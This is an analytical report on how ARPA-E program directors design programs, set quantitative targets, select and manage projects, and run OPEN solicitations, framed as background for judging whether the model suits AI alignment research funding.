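# Program manager discretion and active project management at ARPA-E, and whether they could work for AI alignment research

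## What ARPA-E is and how a project passes through it

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) is a small agency within the US Department of Energy. It pays universities, companies and national laboratories to develop energy technologies that private investors find too uncertain, and it does no research of its own. A January fact sheet (ARPA-E, 2024) gives its total funding since 2009 as $3.68 billion for more than 1,500 projects. AAU, an association of American research universities, gives a presumably later total of $4.21 billion for more than 1,700. Both totals average roughly $2.5 million a project.

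Most public funders of research ask outside experts to rank proposals, fund the highest-ranked ones, and then leave the researchers to manage their own work. ARPA-E relies much more on the judgment of individual staff members. It hires technical experts, called program directors, for terms of about three years. A program director defines a research theme, recommends which teams to fund (against the reviewers' scores if necessary), renegotiates the teams' targets as results come in, and can recommend that the agency stop funding a team. How this arrangement works in energy research, the field Congress created it for, matters a good deal to whether it would also suit research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

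### Origins and legal powers

*Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, a 2005 US National Academies report on how the country could stay competitive, proposed ARPA-E as an energy version of DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Congress authorized the agency in the America COMPETES Act of 2007 but did not fund it until 2009, when it opened with $15 million in regular appropriations and $400 million from that year's economic stimulus. The National Academies, which had proposed the agency, also wrote the fullest account of its early years, *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), an evaluation that the act called for.

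Congress placed ARPA-E outside the energy department's hierarchy, although the 2005 committee had wanted it to report to the department's under secretary for science. Two earlier offices lacked that independence. The energy department ran a division for novel, high-risk research from 1977 to 2000 within its ordinary bureaucracy, but the division never produced the transformation it sought. The Department of Homeland Security got an office modeled on DARPA in 2002. Its mandate was broad on paper, but for most of the office's existence the department held it to conventional research at moderate risk. The National Academies credit ARPA-E with advantages over both offices in law and in resources. The homeland security office had $38 million in fiscal 2007, when DARPA had $3.1 billion, and the energy division had about $10 million a year in the mid-1990s. Their small budgets could explain their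 records about as well as their lack of independence.

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, put DARPA's budget at about $3 billion a year, roughly ten times ARPA-E's, with about 100 program managers (ARPA-E calls them program directors). DARPA's managers can choose projects without consulting outside reviewers, while ARPA-E collects outside reviews. Azoulay and colleagues attribute this difference to politics, since clean energy is easier to attack than defense. DARPA also has one main customer, the military, while ARPA-E's teams must find buyers in ordinary markets. This difference has shrunk because the military now accounts for a small part of the demand for computers and many other technologies it needs. Azoulay and colleagues think the military's clear mission matters more to DARPA than its purchases do.

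ARPA-E's powers come from a single section of federal law, 42 U.S.C. 16538, which PolicyRisk's *Advanced Research Projects Agency—Energy* reprints with the 2020 amendments. The president appoints the director with the consent of the Senate. The director reports directly to the secretary of energy and may not oversee any other program in the department. The agency's budget request and appropriation are separate from the department's. The director may hire up to 120 scientific, engineering and professional staff without regard to the civil service laws, and may set their pay within a ceiling.

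A program director's term lasts at most three years, though the agency may renew it. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) argue that program directors lack the usual reason for caution because they cannot make a career at the agency and so gain nothing from building up a record of safe choices. They do not test this explanation. Both had worked as consultants to the 2017 assessment, which gave them access to the agency's internal records. Much of the quantitative evidence on ARPA-E comes from their work.

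The statute also makes the director responsible for ending programs (time-limited sets of projects under one theme) that are not achieving their goals, and makes program directors responsible for recommending when to restructure or end "whole projects". The congressional report that accompanied the 2007 act said the director was to start projects quickly and "just as quickly terminate or restructure" them if they missed their milestones.

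ARPA-E does this work with a small staff. In 2016 it had about 54 employees, including 16 program directors and 13 advisers on bringing technology to market, plus contractors who help the program directors track projects. Its 2017 appropriation was $306 million. Congress later authorized up to $761 million for fiscal 2025, which limits what it may appropriate but doesn't itself provide money, and the president's request for fiscal 2026 proposed a 57 percent cut, according to MeriTalk's *ARPA-E Nominee Pledges Support for Critical Tech Despite Proposed Budget Cut*.

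### From announcement to award

Suppose a university team has a design for a flat solar panel that concentrates sunlight onto very small cells. The team can apply when ARPA-E publishes a funding announcement that covers its idea. In December 2014 the agency published one for such panels, called MOSAIC, with numerical targets for efficiency, production cost, thickness and wear. An announcement like this opens a focused program, in which every project addresses the same technical challenge. About every three years the agency also issues an OPEN solicitation, which accepts ideas from any area of energy technology. Applications go through the same stages in both cases.

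The team first writes a concept paper of five to seven pages. Outside experts score it, giving half the weight to the impact the technology would have if it succeeded and half to its scientific and technical merit. The agency still uses the question of impact to sum up its mandate. *From Hunting Submarines to Hunting Energy Breakthroughs* (Ruiz, 2026) quotes the director, Conner Prochaska, as putting it this way: "if it works, will it matter?" The program director then considers the scores and comments, but isn't bound by them, in drawing up a list of teams to encourage to submit full proposals. The program director settles the list with a merit review board, which he or she usually chairs, and the agency's director approves it. This stage is meant to spare weak applicants the work of writing a full proposal. According to the National Academies, it also gives program directors an early chance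 to shape projects.

An encouraged team submits a full application with a schedule, a budget and proposed milestones, which are technical results with due dates. The team must also list its other sources of money and explain why they will not fund this project. By law, ARPA-E may fund a project only if the applicant has made sufficient attempts to raise private finance or indicates that the project could not survive commercially on its own.

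A second set of outside reviewers rates the application from 1 to 5 on four criteria. In the announcements that the National Academies describe, impact, technical merit and the team's qualifications carry 30 percent each, and the management plan carries 10 percent. A reviewer who gives the solar team 5 for impact, 3 for merit, 4 for qualifications and 4 for management has therefore given it an overall score of

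0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.0.

The reviewers also write comments, which the agency values above the scores, and they meet as a panel to discuss the applications. Unlike DARPA, ARPA-E then sends the reviews to the applicants before it decides anything, and the team may reply, usually in no more than four pages. If a reviewer has misread the optics of the solar panel, the team can point this out to the program director in time to affect the decision.

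The program director considers the application, the reviews and the reply, then recommends which proposals to fund, and the agency's director decides. A program director with a conflict of interest hands the proposal to a colleague. The sources word this differently. The statute describes program directors as "selecting" projects on merit, while the National Academies attribute the formal recommendation to the merit review board, which the program director usually chairs. The National Academies state plainly that only the agency's director may make funding decisions. It is less certain how much this limits the program director's discretion. Agency staff told Goldstein and Kearney that the director follows the program director's recommendation in the "vast majority" of cases, but this comes from interviews rather than a count of decisions. It also cannot show how often program directors hold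 back a proposal because they expect the director to refuse it.

By the end of 2015, teams had submitted 10,227 concept papers and 2,335 full applications. ARPA-E encouraged 19 percent of the concept papers and selected 24 percent of the full applications, so a team that submitted a concept paper had about a 5 percent chance of being selected. (The full applications outnumber the encouraged concept papers because some announcements skipped the first stage and because the data omit concept papers from 2009.) There was limited overlap between the selected projects and the ones that reviewers scored highest.

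### Negotiation, reviews and the end of a project

Selection only entitles the solar team to negotiate. The agency expects this to take about 90 days, during which the two sides agree on a budget, patent rights and, most importantly, a work plan with milestones. Some of these are go/no-go milestones, which the team must meet to keep its funding. The team must also cover part of the cost, normally at least 20 percent, though universities and nonprofits cover as little as 5 percent. It must also write a plan for getting the technology to market.

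The awards in the National Academies' data average $2.3 million, and the largest is $9.1 million. A small proof-of-concept project costs under $1 million and lasts 6 to 18 months, while a project that aims at a laboratory prototype typically lasts three years. ARPA-E sets aside the full award at the start, so a later budget cut in Congress cannot leave a team that is meeting its milestones without funding, and any decision to stop a project is the agency's own.

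The contract is usually a cooperative agreement, a federal award in which the agency expects to take a substantial part in the work. ARPA-E's standard terms let it intervene at any time and redirect the technical work. If the team misses a go/no-go milestone or another agreed result, the agency may pause, redirect or end the project. According to Azoulay and colleagues, ARPA agencies are unusual among public grant-makers in keeping this kind of control after they have committed the money. Grant-makers usually let researchers, especially academic scientists, direct the work themselves.

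Work begins with a kickoff meeting for all the teams in the program. The solar team, now called a "performer", reports every quarter and meets its program director at least as often, with site visits and calls in between. Each quarter the program director rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed significant milestones and may not recover. Changes to the budget, schedule or milestones can follow. The routine appears to have changed little, as Bennet (2026), in *ARPA-E Acting Director Jennifer Gerbi Discusses High-Risk, High-Reward Investments*, reports the same quarterly reviews and "substantial involvement".

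The person rating a project may well change before it finishes. Program directors spend their first 12 to 18 months designing a program and managing inherited projects, so a three-year project that starts halfway through a director's term will outlast it. In the National Academies' data, 70 percent of projects had at least one change of program director. After controlling for organization type, award size and planned project length, the analysis found no relation between these changes and early termination or a project's final rating, which is surprising in a system that relies so heavily on individual judgment. However, the data cover only the agency's first six years, and the new program director's rating is an imperfect measure of what the team lost when the previous one left.

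Most projects run to their planned end or past it. The average project lasted half a year longer and received $0.2 million more than originally planned. ARPA-E may extend its support for a promising team that is looking for its next funder, but it does not support a technology through the later stages of development. Other offices in the energy department often do. If the solar panel works, a company, an investor or another public program has to support its further development.

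## How program directors design a program and set its technical targets

A focused program usually begins as an idea that a candidate for program director pitches when applying for the job. The National Academies found that almost all new programs arose this way. ARPA-E's leaders therefore influence the choice of subjects mainly through hiring. In an example from Azoulay and colleagues, they might hire someone with experience in geology in the hope that this person will explore advanced geothermal energy, but they leave the new director fairly free to decide. The first program directors had even more freedom because the agency had no programs yet. Later, the agency identified some areas as strategic and hired people with expertise in them.

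Designing a program can take half of a program director's three-year term, so a director typically creates only one. The program might have $30 million to divide among ten teams. A director who picks the wrong problem or sets the wrong targets will probably not have time to design another program.

### From an idea to a funding announcement

Designing a program starts with what ARPA-E calls a "deep dive" into the field. The program director and other technical staff read the literature, visit universities and companies, go to conferences and sometimes commission outside studies. The agency may also publish a request for information, inviting anyone to answer technical questions. One of the first program directors spent six months asking people in the energy field what research on electricity grids was missing.

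Program directors look for "white space", useful research that neither companies nor other public programs are likely to fund. White space can be a gap in funding, such as when a technology has worked in a first laboratory experiment but found no funder for the next step, or a capability slightly beyond what anyone can build today. To check that a space is empty, program directors describe their ideas to research managers elsewhere in the Department of Energy and ask who is already working on them. One program director considered it a good sign "if you get blank stares or they say 'that will never work'". This is a weak test by itself, because experts respond the same way to ideas that really will never work, but it helps establish that the department isn't already funding the idea.

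The program director then invites scientists, engineers and business people to a workshop. They discuss the state of the art, the main obstacles and possible solutions, and they look for performance targets that the technical community considers aggressive but reachable. Some workshops lead to no program. Azoulay and colleagues think the workshops also have a lasting effect, because they start to build a community of people who would not otherwise talk to each other. But the experts may well apply for the program's funding later, which gives them a reason to argue for targets that suit their own technology. The program director needs enough expertise to notice this.

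After the workshop, the program director may propose a program, but must answer a standard set of questions before the program can go forward. DARPA, from which ARPA-E took many of its practices, has a well-known list of such questions from George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. The table below paraphrases Heilmeier's questions and answers them for SWITCHES, an ARPA-E program on transistors that control large electric currents. The answers are illustrative and are not the program director's own words. They draw on a National Academies case study, except for the budget, which comes from Silicon Semiconductor's *Silicon not cast out for ARPA-E power device funding*.

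| Heilmeier's question | An answer for SWITCHES |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Make transistors that switch high voltages with smaller losses and cost no more than silicon ones |
| How do people do it now, and what limits them? | Over 95 percent of industrial power circuits use silicon transistors, which become increasingly inefficient above 400 to 500 volts |
| What is new in your approach, and why should it work? | Gallium nitride, silicon carbide and diamond can in theory far outperform silicon |
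| Who will care if you succeed? | Makers of electric cars, motor drives, and wind and solar equipment |
| What are the risks? | The new devices could be a decade away from profit, and the tooling is costly |
| How much will it cost? | $25 million |
| How long will it take? | About three years of research, then two to five more to reach a product that a factory can make |
| Which tests, midway and at the end, will show success? | Crack-free base material, then working devices at rising voltages, then a 1,200-volt, 100-ampere device for under $0.10 per ampere |

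The program director next defends the proposal in front of all the other program directors, whose job is to find its weaknesses. ARPA-E calls this "constructive confrontation", a practice it adapted from Andy Grove, the head of the chip maker Intel. Colleagues may attack an idea on its technical merits without fear of reprisal, and the presenter assumes that they want to make it stronger. Several former program directors told the National Academies that the worst response to a first pitch was no challenge at all. The agency also requires all program directors to be in the office for "Program Director Week", held twice a month, partly so that they know and trust each other. This evidence comes from interviews, which can show that staff value the practice but not that it stops weak programs. Program directors could also criticize more gently because they know they will have to present their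 own proposals.

The program director revises the proposal and takes it to the agency's director, who either approves it or asks for more exploration. After approval, ARPA-E publishes the funding announcement. In December 2026 the agency launched FASTER, which *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (Patel, 2026) describes as a test of a new approach to exploratory research. Its aims include making funding decisions faster and finding opportunities outside the established programs.

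### How a target follows from the existing technology

According to Azoulay and colleagues, an ARPA agency needs a mission with quantifiable goals and subgoals so that it can track its progress. They cite the BRAIN Initiative of the US National Institutes of Health as a poor fit for the ARPA model because it aims to revolutionize our understanding of the human brain, and there is no practical way to measure that understanding.

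Energy goals are usually easier to quantify because a new technology has to displace an existing one whose price and performance are known. The program director can estimate the point at which buyers would switch, then work backward to what researchers must achieve.

One example is BEEST (Batteries for Electrical Energy Storage in Transportation), an early ARPA-E program. Battery systems for electric cars cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour at the time. ARPA-E set a target of $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, for a battery that would also store more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and 300 watt-hours per liter.

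A rough calculation, using illustrative round numbers that are not ARPA-E's, shows why a price in this region matters. An electric car that travels 4 miles on a kilowatt-hour needs a 40-kilowatt-hour battery for a range of 160 miles. That battery would have cost $32,000 to $48,000 at the old prices and would cost $10,000 at the target price.

The incumbent is the gasoline car. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year at 30 miles per gallon buys 400 gallons, which cost $1,200 at $3 a gallon. The electric car needs 3,000 kilowatt-hours for the same distance, which cost $360 at 12 cents each. The driver of the electric car therefore saves $840 a year. If the battery lasts ten years, the savings pay for it at a price of

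($1,200 − $360) × 10 ÷ 40 = $210 per kilowatt-hour.

An electric car needs no engine or fuel system, which raises this break-even price, while interest on the battery's cost lowers it. The $250 target is close to the break-even price either way. At $800 per kilowatt-hour, the savings would cover only about a quarter of the battery's cost. Ordinary improvement would not have closed this gap, because a battery 20 percent cheaper would still have cost about three times the break-even price.

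The other two targets rule out batteries that are cheap but too heavy or too bulky. A 40-kilowatt-hour battery that meets them weighs at most 200 kilograms and takes up at most 133 liters. Lead-acid batteries are cheap, but they store only about 35 watt-hours per kilogram, so one with this capacity would weigh more than a metric ton.

A team therefore has to show that one design can meet all three targets. This is harder for a complete battery system than for a single cell, since the casing, cooling and electronics add weight and cost but store no energy. The team can weigh and measure a prototype, then discharge it to see how much energy it holds. But it has to calculate what the battery would cost in mass production, because a few handmade cells cost far more than factory-made ones would. The result depends on what the team assumes about materials, defects and the size of the factory.

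The same problem arose in GRIDS, a 2010 program on storage for the electricity grid, in which teams had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour to qualify for funding. GRIDS and BEEST both covered batteries, but a grid battery competes with power plants rather than gasoline engines, so its break-even price is different. Its weight also hardly matters.

For SWITCHES, ARPA-E started from the prices that an electronics distributor charged for high-voltage silicon devices and set a target of less than $0.10 per ampere for a device rated at 1,200 volts and 100 amperes, or less than $10 per device. ARPA-E slides published by Sandia National Laboratories (2023) describe the aim as "functional cost parity" with silicon. Parity matters because silicon is cheap and manufacturers already have silicon suppliers. Unlike BEEST teams, which had to make the battery much cheaper, SWITCHES teams had to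 make a better transistor at the price that buyers already paid.

A program director can set different limits for different designs within one program. MOSAIC, the solar program behind the earlier flat-panel example, aimed to convert sunlight to electricity 50 percent better than ordinary flat panels do. For sunny regions, ARPA-E turned this aim into targets of an efficiency above 30 percent, a height under 2.5 centimeters and a performance loss under 1 percent a year. It limited the production cost to $125 per square meter for panels that an outside mechanism turns toward the sun, and to $150 for panels with a built-in tracking mechanism. The second limit is presumably $25 higher because those panels save the cost of the outside mechanism. In sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter, a 30 percent efficient panel produces 300 watts per square meter, so the limits come to about 42 and 50 cents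 per watt.

Some targets come from physics. For SUPERHOT, a geothermal program that began with a funding call in 2025, ARPA-E's project descriptions specify temperatures above 375 degrees Celsius and pressures above 22 megapascals. Both are close to the critical point of water, beyond which liquid and steam are no longer distinct and the fluid from a well can carry much more energy than ordinary hot water. *ARPA-E Picks 8 Superhot Geothermal Projects for $30M* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that ARPA-E selected eight projects in November 2026 for up to $30 million in total.

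SUPERHOT also has commercial aims. ARPA-E wants to more than triple the output of a well, and the advances could help deliver 10 to 20 gigawatts of power at less than $30 per megawatt-hour by 2040. If the projects last about three years, as ARPA-E's usually do, they cannot test that price directly and can show only that a pipe, a cement or a well design survives the conditions it depends on.

The target for UNLOCK, which ARPA-E announced in 2026, is simpler. In KRWG's *U.S. Department of Energy announces new federal funding* (2026), the agency's director, Conner Prochaska, said the goal was to double the recovery of underground resources. He cited estimates that companies leave 80 percent or more of the resource in the ground. If they now recover 20 percent, the goal would be 40 percent. The program has $45 million for roughly ten projects and covers oil, gas, geothermal power and critical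 minerals. Recovery means something different for each of these, so the goal of doubling it can be tested only if each project has its own baseline and an agreed way to measure improvement. Prochaska said most companies would be excited by an improvement of 1 or 2 percent, which helps to explain why the agency sets its goal so high.

### What numerical targets are good for

Shared targets make it easier to compare proposals. A battery with a new chemistry and one made by a new manufacturing process have little in common technically, but reviewers can compare their expected weight and cost per kilowatt-hour. ARPA-E's announcements divide a program into categories, each with its own targets, and applicants must name the category their technology fits.

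A target also leaves the method open, so one program can support several routes to the same goal. Silicon Semiconductor reported that even silicon could compete for SWITCHES money if an innovation made it good enough. ARPA-E funded 14 projects, 11 on gallium nitride, two on diamond and one on silicon carbide. Program directors told federal auditors in 2012 that they may back a range of approaches with different levels of risk to make it more likely that at least one will work.

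How much this helps depends on whether the projects can fail for the same reason. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 14 SWITCHES projects had a 10 percent chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.77.

But the 11 gallium nitride projects shared a material. If they all succeeded or failed together, the program would have only four independent chances, and the probability of at least one success would drop to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. A real program would fall somewhere between this case and full independence. A program director who wants several routes to one goal therefore has to consider what the projects have in common as well as how many there are.

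Finally, a numerical target gives the program director a basis for stopping a project. Azoulay and colleagues point out that specific program targets translate into the concrete benchmarks a program director needs to manage each project. A team that has fallen far short of an agreed number will find it harder to argue that the program director is stopping the project out of dislike or a change of fashion. ARPA-E canceled two of the 14 SWITCHES projects within two years, which the National Academies took as a sign of active oversight.

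Turning a program's target into milestones for each project takes judgment. According to the slides published by Sandia National Laboratories, six of the SWITCHES projects were developing large, low-cost gallium nitride crystals, the base material on which others would build transistors. These teams could not meet a price-per-ampere target by themselves because they were not making transistors. They needed milestones for the crystal, and somebody had to work out how good and how cheap it had to be to make a $10 device possible. If this estimate is wrong, the program can miss its target even when every team meets its milestones.

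### How targets go wrong

A target may measure something that doesn't decide whether people adopt the technology. The National Academies thought SWITCHES had a good mix of projects but worried about who would manufacture the result. Of the 11 notable companies they named in high-power electronics, only Transphorm appeared to be taking part. Most of the companies working on the new materials were too small to pay for the further two to five years of development. A team could therefore build a transistor with the right projected price and still find no company able to make it. Price per ampere was a sensible thing to measure, but no measurement of the device could show whether there would be a manufacturer.

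Market conditions can also change during the research. In the electric car calculation, the break-even price of a battery is $210 per kilowatt-hour when gasoline costs $3 a gallon, $310 when it costs $4, and $110 when it costs $2. A change in the price of oil could therefore make a successful battery project commercially useless, or make a failed one nearly viable.

Existing technologies also improve. Ordinary lithium-ion batteries have become much cheaper since BEEST began and now cost well under its target of $250 per kilowatt-hour, so a new kind of battery that only just met that target would struggle to find buyers today. ARPA-E's program directors can partly protect against this by changing a project's milestones, but only if they track existing technologies as well as their own teams.

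A target can affect the market. Azoulay and colleagues report that the GRIDS figure of $100 per kilowatt-hour became the industry's de facto cost benchmark. Their evidence is an article about one company that claimed to have brought its battery systems below that price. This suggests that the company found the number worth advertising, though companies might have settled on a round figure like $100 without ARPA-E.

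Applicants may also game the targets, particularly when a target is a projected cost. An applicant whose honest estimate is $130 per kilowatt-hour can reach $100 by assuming a larger factory or fewer defective cells, and neither assumption is easy to disprove before the factory exists. GRIDS gave applicants a strong reason to do this because they could not get funding without a projection that met the target. An expert program director can challenge such assumptions, which is one argument for having one choose the projects. Physical targets are harder to manipulate, though a team may still neglect qualities that the announcement leaves out. For example, a battery developer who only has to meet limits on weight, volume and price could do so by making a battery that doesn't last as long.

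Targets might also do harm simply by being too ambitious. *Managing Highly Innovative Projects* (Erzurumlu, Davies and Joglekar) studied 207 ARPA-E projects and concluded that "stretched" performance goals, meaning goals far beyond existing technology, were associated with a lower project valuation. However, "valuation" here is just the amount of money ARPA-E announced for the project, which does not measure what the technology was worth or whether the research succeeded.

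Their measure of stretched goals is also indirect. They searched public project descriptions for 260 keywords and grouped the words statistically into themes, three of which (complexity, novelty and efficiency) they treated as performance goals. Across all 207 projects, only efficiency had a statistically significant relation to award size. Projects whose descriptions used more efficiency words tended to receive smaller awards, but this is weak evidence because the result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Among start-ups, using more efficiency words also went with smaller awards, but among established firms it went with larger ones.

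Awards also differ in size for more ordinary reasons. Proof-of-concept projects receive much less than prototype projects, and teams may well describe the two kinds in different words. Counting words also cannot distinguish a team that promises to beat its target by 5 percent from one that promises to double it. Erzurumlu and colleagues therefore provide no evidence on whether harder targets lead to better or worse research. This would be difficult to find out from ARPA-E's own programs, because teams in the same category start from the same targets, and programs with easier and harder targets also differ in technology, budget and program director.

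## Open calls for any idea, compared with focused programs

A focused program can only fund ideas that address a problem a program director has already chosen, and it accepts applications for only a short time. Someone who invents a better battery after the battery program has closed, or who works in a field that no program director knows well, has nowhere to apply. ARPA-E's first staff therefore decided to add occasional calls for ideas from any area of energy technology. According to the National Academies, they wanted proposals that nobody at the agency had thought of, and hoped that some would inspire whole new programs. Jennifer Gerbi, then the acting director, gave much the same reason in January 2026, when she said that the open model finds "areas that we had no idea existed", as quoted by Bennet.

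These OPEN solicitations are a large part of ARPA-E's work and accounted for about a third of its funding in the agency's early years.

### The rounds so far

ARPA-E's first funding announcement, in May 2009, was an open call. The agency had no programs yet, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until October. Applicants submitted about 3,700 concept papers. ARPA-E encouraged full applications for 334 of them (9 percent) and selected 37 (1 percent). By mid-January 2010 it had made awards to 35 of the 37.

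ARPA-E's annual report for fiscal 2022 (ARPA-E, 2024) gives the size of each of the first five rounds at the time of selection. It lists 41 projects for 2009, so the agency presumably added a few to the original 37. The 2018 figures include "OPEN+ cohorts", groups of projects on related topics. The averages are calculated from the other two columns.

| Round | Projects | Funding ($ million) | Average per project ($ million) |
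|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN 2009 | 41 | 174.0 | 4.2 |
| OPEN 2012 | 66 | 171.0 | 2.6 |
| OPEN 2015 | 39 | 124.0 | 3.2 |
| OPEN 2018 | 77 | 202.8 | 2.6 |
| OPEN 2021 | 68 | 175.0 | 2.6 |

ARPA-E issued its sixth open call, *Vision OPEN 2024*, on May 22, 2024, with about $150 million to award. Some of that money has gone to projects on fusion, fission and new materials, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL researchers take on new energy challenges with ARPA-E funding*.

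ARPA-E announced up to $100 million for OPEN 2021 in February 2021 and selected $175 million of projects a year later. None of the seven focused programs in the same annual report exceeded its announced amount. ARPA-E offered up to $299 million for those programs in total and selected projects worth $269 million. One possible reason for the difference is that a narrow problem attracts a limited number of good proposals, while a call for any idea rarely runs out of them. But an OPEN round is also a convenient place to spend extra money, because nobody has to design a new program first.

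### Who sets the problem, and how anyone compares the answers

Gerbi said that in a focused program, an individual director "decides what problem to solve and why". In an OPEN round, the applicants decide, as long as the idea serves the agency's mission. ARPA-E can still suggest a direction, as it did in its 2024 call by describing an electricity grid that cannot meet growing demand and a need to make carbon-based materials without emitting greenhouse gases. These problems are much broader than how to make a battery at $250 per kilowatt-hour.

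The National Academies write that OPEN and focused announcements both divide the subject into technical categories with performance targets. Their example of such targets comes from a focused program, though, and no single target could apply to every project in an OPEN round.

The 2021 winners show how different the projects can be. They included a process for making cement ingredients from industrial waste ($3.6 million), a superconducting electric motor ($5.8 million) and a way to install anchors for floating wind turbines ($0.8 million). Reviewers have no shared measure, such as cost per kilowatt-hour, for ranking a motor against an anchor. They can ask how much each would improve on the existing technology in its own field, but somebody then has to decide which improvement matters more.

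One way to do this is to convert everything into a common unit, such as tons of carbon dioxide avoided. Suppose one project could halve the emissions of an industry that emits 100 million tons a year, and might reach 10 percent of that industry. Another could cut emissions by 90 percent in an industry that emits 20 million tons, and might reach 30 percent of it. The yearly savings would be

0.5 × 0.10 × 100 = 5.0 million tons and 0.9 × 0.30 × 20 = 5.4 million tons.

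The second project looks slightly better, but if the first reached 12 percent of its industry instead of 10, it would save 6 million tons and rank higher. (All these numbers are invented.) The ranking depends on guesses about market share that nobody can check for years. A focused program needs such guesses too, but the program director makes them once, when choosing the problem, and they affect most proposals in roughly the same way.

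Review scores are also harder to compare in an OPEN round. A 4 from experts on motors and a 4 from experts on cement may reflect different standards, and no reviewer is likely to know both fields well enough to tell. This leaves more to the judgment of ARPA-E's own staff.

An OPEN round also needs more program directors than a focused program, because it has no single designer to chair its merit review board and covers more fields than one person can judge. Program directors told the National Academies that they could each support roughly 20 projects at a time, so the 68 projects of OPEN 2021 would have needed at least four directors. When several directors share the choice, one person's blind spot is less likely to shape the whole round. But directors who disagree may find it easier to divide the money between their fields than to agree on which proposals are best. Goldstein and Kearney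 left OPEN proposals out of their study of how program directors select projects, so its results cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

### Milestones without a common target

ARPA-E sets a project's milestones by working backward from the result it hopes to have at the end, and the first go/no-go milestone typically comes early in the second year. The announcement for a focused program already specifies much of the final target, but in an OPEN project the team and the program director have to agree on it during negotiations. For example, a motor team might aim for a certain power per kilogram, and a cement team for a certain purity and cost.

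A milestone for an OPEN project can be as specific and testable as one in a focused program, but the program director has less to compare the result with. If three of ten battery teams in a focused program reach a target energy density, the program director knows the target was achievable and can ask what those three did differently. If the only motor team in an OPEN round misses its milestone, the program director can't use other teams' results to tell whether the method was poor or the milestone was unrealistic. The program director also may not have spent months studying motors, as the designer of a motor program would have.

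Applicants and the agency have different interests when they set milestones. According to the National Academies, teams tend to propose results they are confident they can achieve, while ARPA-E pushes for milestones that are "to the edge, but not over". In a focused program, the workshop and the other proposals help the program director judge where that edge is. For an OPEN project, the director depends more on outside reviewers and on what the team says.

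### Why so few OPEN applicants succeed

On average, ARPA-E selects about 2 percent of teams that submit a concept paper to an OPEN round, compared with about 11 percent in focused programs. The OPEN figure leaves out 2009, for which the National Academies had no data on concept papers. The focused figure averages very different programs, some of which selected around 30 percent.

OPEN rounds receive more concept papers for each dollar available than focused programs do. Anyone in energy research can apply to an OPEN round, while a focused announcement discourages many people because they can see that their technology doesn't address the problem or cannot meet the target. OPEN rounds also come only every three years, so ideas build up between them. Their lower selection rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OPEN projects are better, because the rate depends on the number of applicants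 as well as on the standard they have to meet.

A low rate can even go with worse projects. Suppose an OPEN round receives 2,000 concept papers, of which 2 percent are truly strong, and a focused program receives 100, of which 20 percent are strong. In both cases the reviewers recognize 90 percent of the strong proposals but also mistake 10 percent of the weak ones for strong. They would approve 36 strong and 196 weak proposals in the OPEN round, and 18 strong and 8 weak ones in the focused program. The share of approved proposals that are really strong would be

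36 ÷ (36 + 196) ≈ 0.16 in the OPEN round and 18 ÷ (18 + 8) ≈ 0.69 in the focused program.

If the agency then funded 40 of the approved OPEN proposals and 11 of the approved focused ones, chosen at random, the selection rates would be 2 percent and 11 percent, as in ARPA-E's data. The focused program would have a far higher proportion of strong projects despite its higher selection rate. If both pools had the same proportion of strong proposals, the two sets of projects would be equally good even though the selection rates differed.

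These numbers are invented, and real reviewers and program directors do better than picking at random from the approved proposals. People who can recognize the best ideas may find some in a large pool that no focused program would have attracted. Deciding which route produces better research would require comparing the projects' results, not their selection rates.

At a selection rate of 2 percent, teams write 50 concept papers for every project funded. At five to seven pages each, that is 250 to 350 pages per award, not counting full applications.

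### From an OPEN project to a focused program

If an OPEN project reveals a promising field, a program director can build a focused program around it. The National Academies say ARPA-E's founders hoped this would happen, but give no example in that passage.

ARPA-E's annual report for fiscal 2022 contains a possible case. In February 2022 the agency selected at least three OPEN projects on cooling. Nokia received $2.1 million to reduce the energy needed to cool data servers, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces $175 Million for Novel Clean Energy Technology Projects*. IBM received $2.6 million for two-phase cooling, in which a liquid carries heat away by boiling, and Chilldyne received $0.8 million for a plate that also cools by boiling. Seven months later ARPA-E announced COOLERCHIPS, a focused program on cooling data centers. The program's target was cooling that uses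 less than 5 percent as much energy as the computers, anywhere in the United States and at any time of year. The agency selected 15 projects for $40 million.

The order of events fits the founders' hope, but it is weak evidence that the OPEN projects led to COOLERCHIPS. ARPA-E does not mention the projects when it describes the program. Seven months is also too short for the three teams to have produced much that could shape the program, since negotiating an award takes about three of those months and designing a program can take more than a year. The proposals themselves could have helped, since ARPA-E had been reading them since 2021. It is just as possible that program directors chose the OPEN projects because they were already interested in data centers.

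Since 2019 ARPA-E has tried out fields more deliberately by funding small groups of projects on what it calls Exploratory Topics, partly to find out whether a topic deserves a full program. By the end of fiscal 2022 it had funded 147 projects through the first of these solicitations, with a total of $138.7 million, or about $940,000 per project on average. The agency chooses the topics, so an applicant with an idea outside them still needs an OPEN round.

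One of the topics, announced in September 2022 with up to $10 million in funding, covers low-energy nuclear reactions, a disputed type of nuclear reaction said to occur near room temperature. ARPA-E asked teams to test specific hypotheses, with better control of the experimental variables, and to seek evidence that a leading scientific journal would publish. It set no target for price or efficiency. This is unusual for an agency that normally starts from what buyers would pay, but a cost target would probably mean little for an effect that may not exist.

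### Why the window opens only every three years

Each of DARPA's technical offices keeps a standing announcement open, so a researcher can submit an idea at any time, and a program manager can fund it even if it fits no current program. ARPA-E, by contrast, usually accepts OPEN submissions for only 90 to 120 days every three years.

If an open call accepts submissions for 120 days every three years, an idea that arrives at a random time has an 89 percent chance of missing the window. Its inventor then waits an average of 16 months for the next one. The 2021 round took another year from announcement to selection, and negotiations take about three months. The total wait before work starts is therefore about two and a half years, nearly as long as a typical ARPA-E project. In 2024 the effective window was shorter than 120 days, because concept papers were due 55 days after the announcement.

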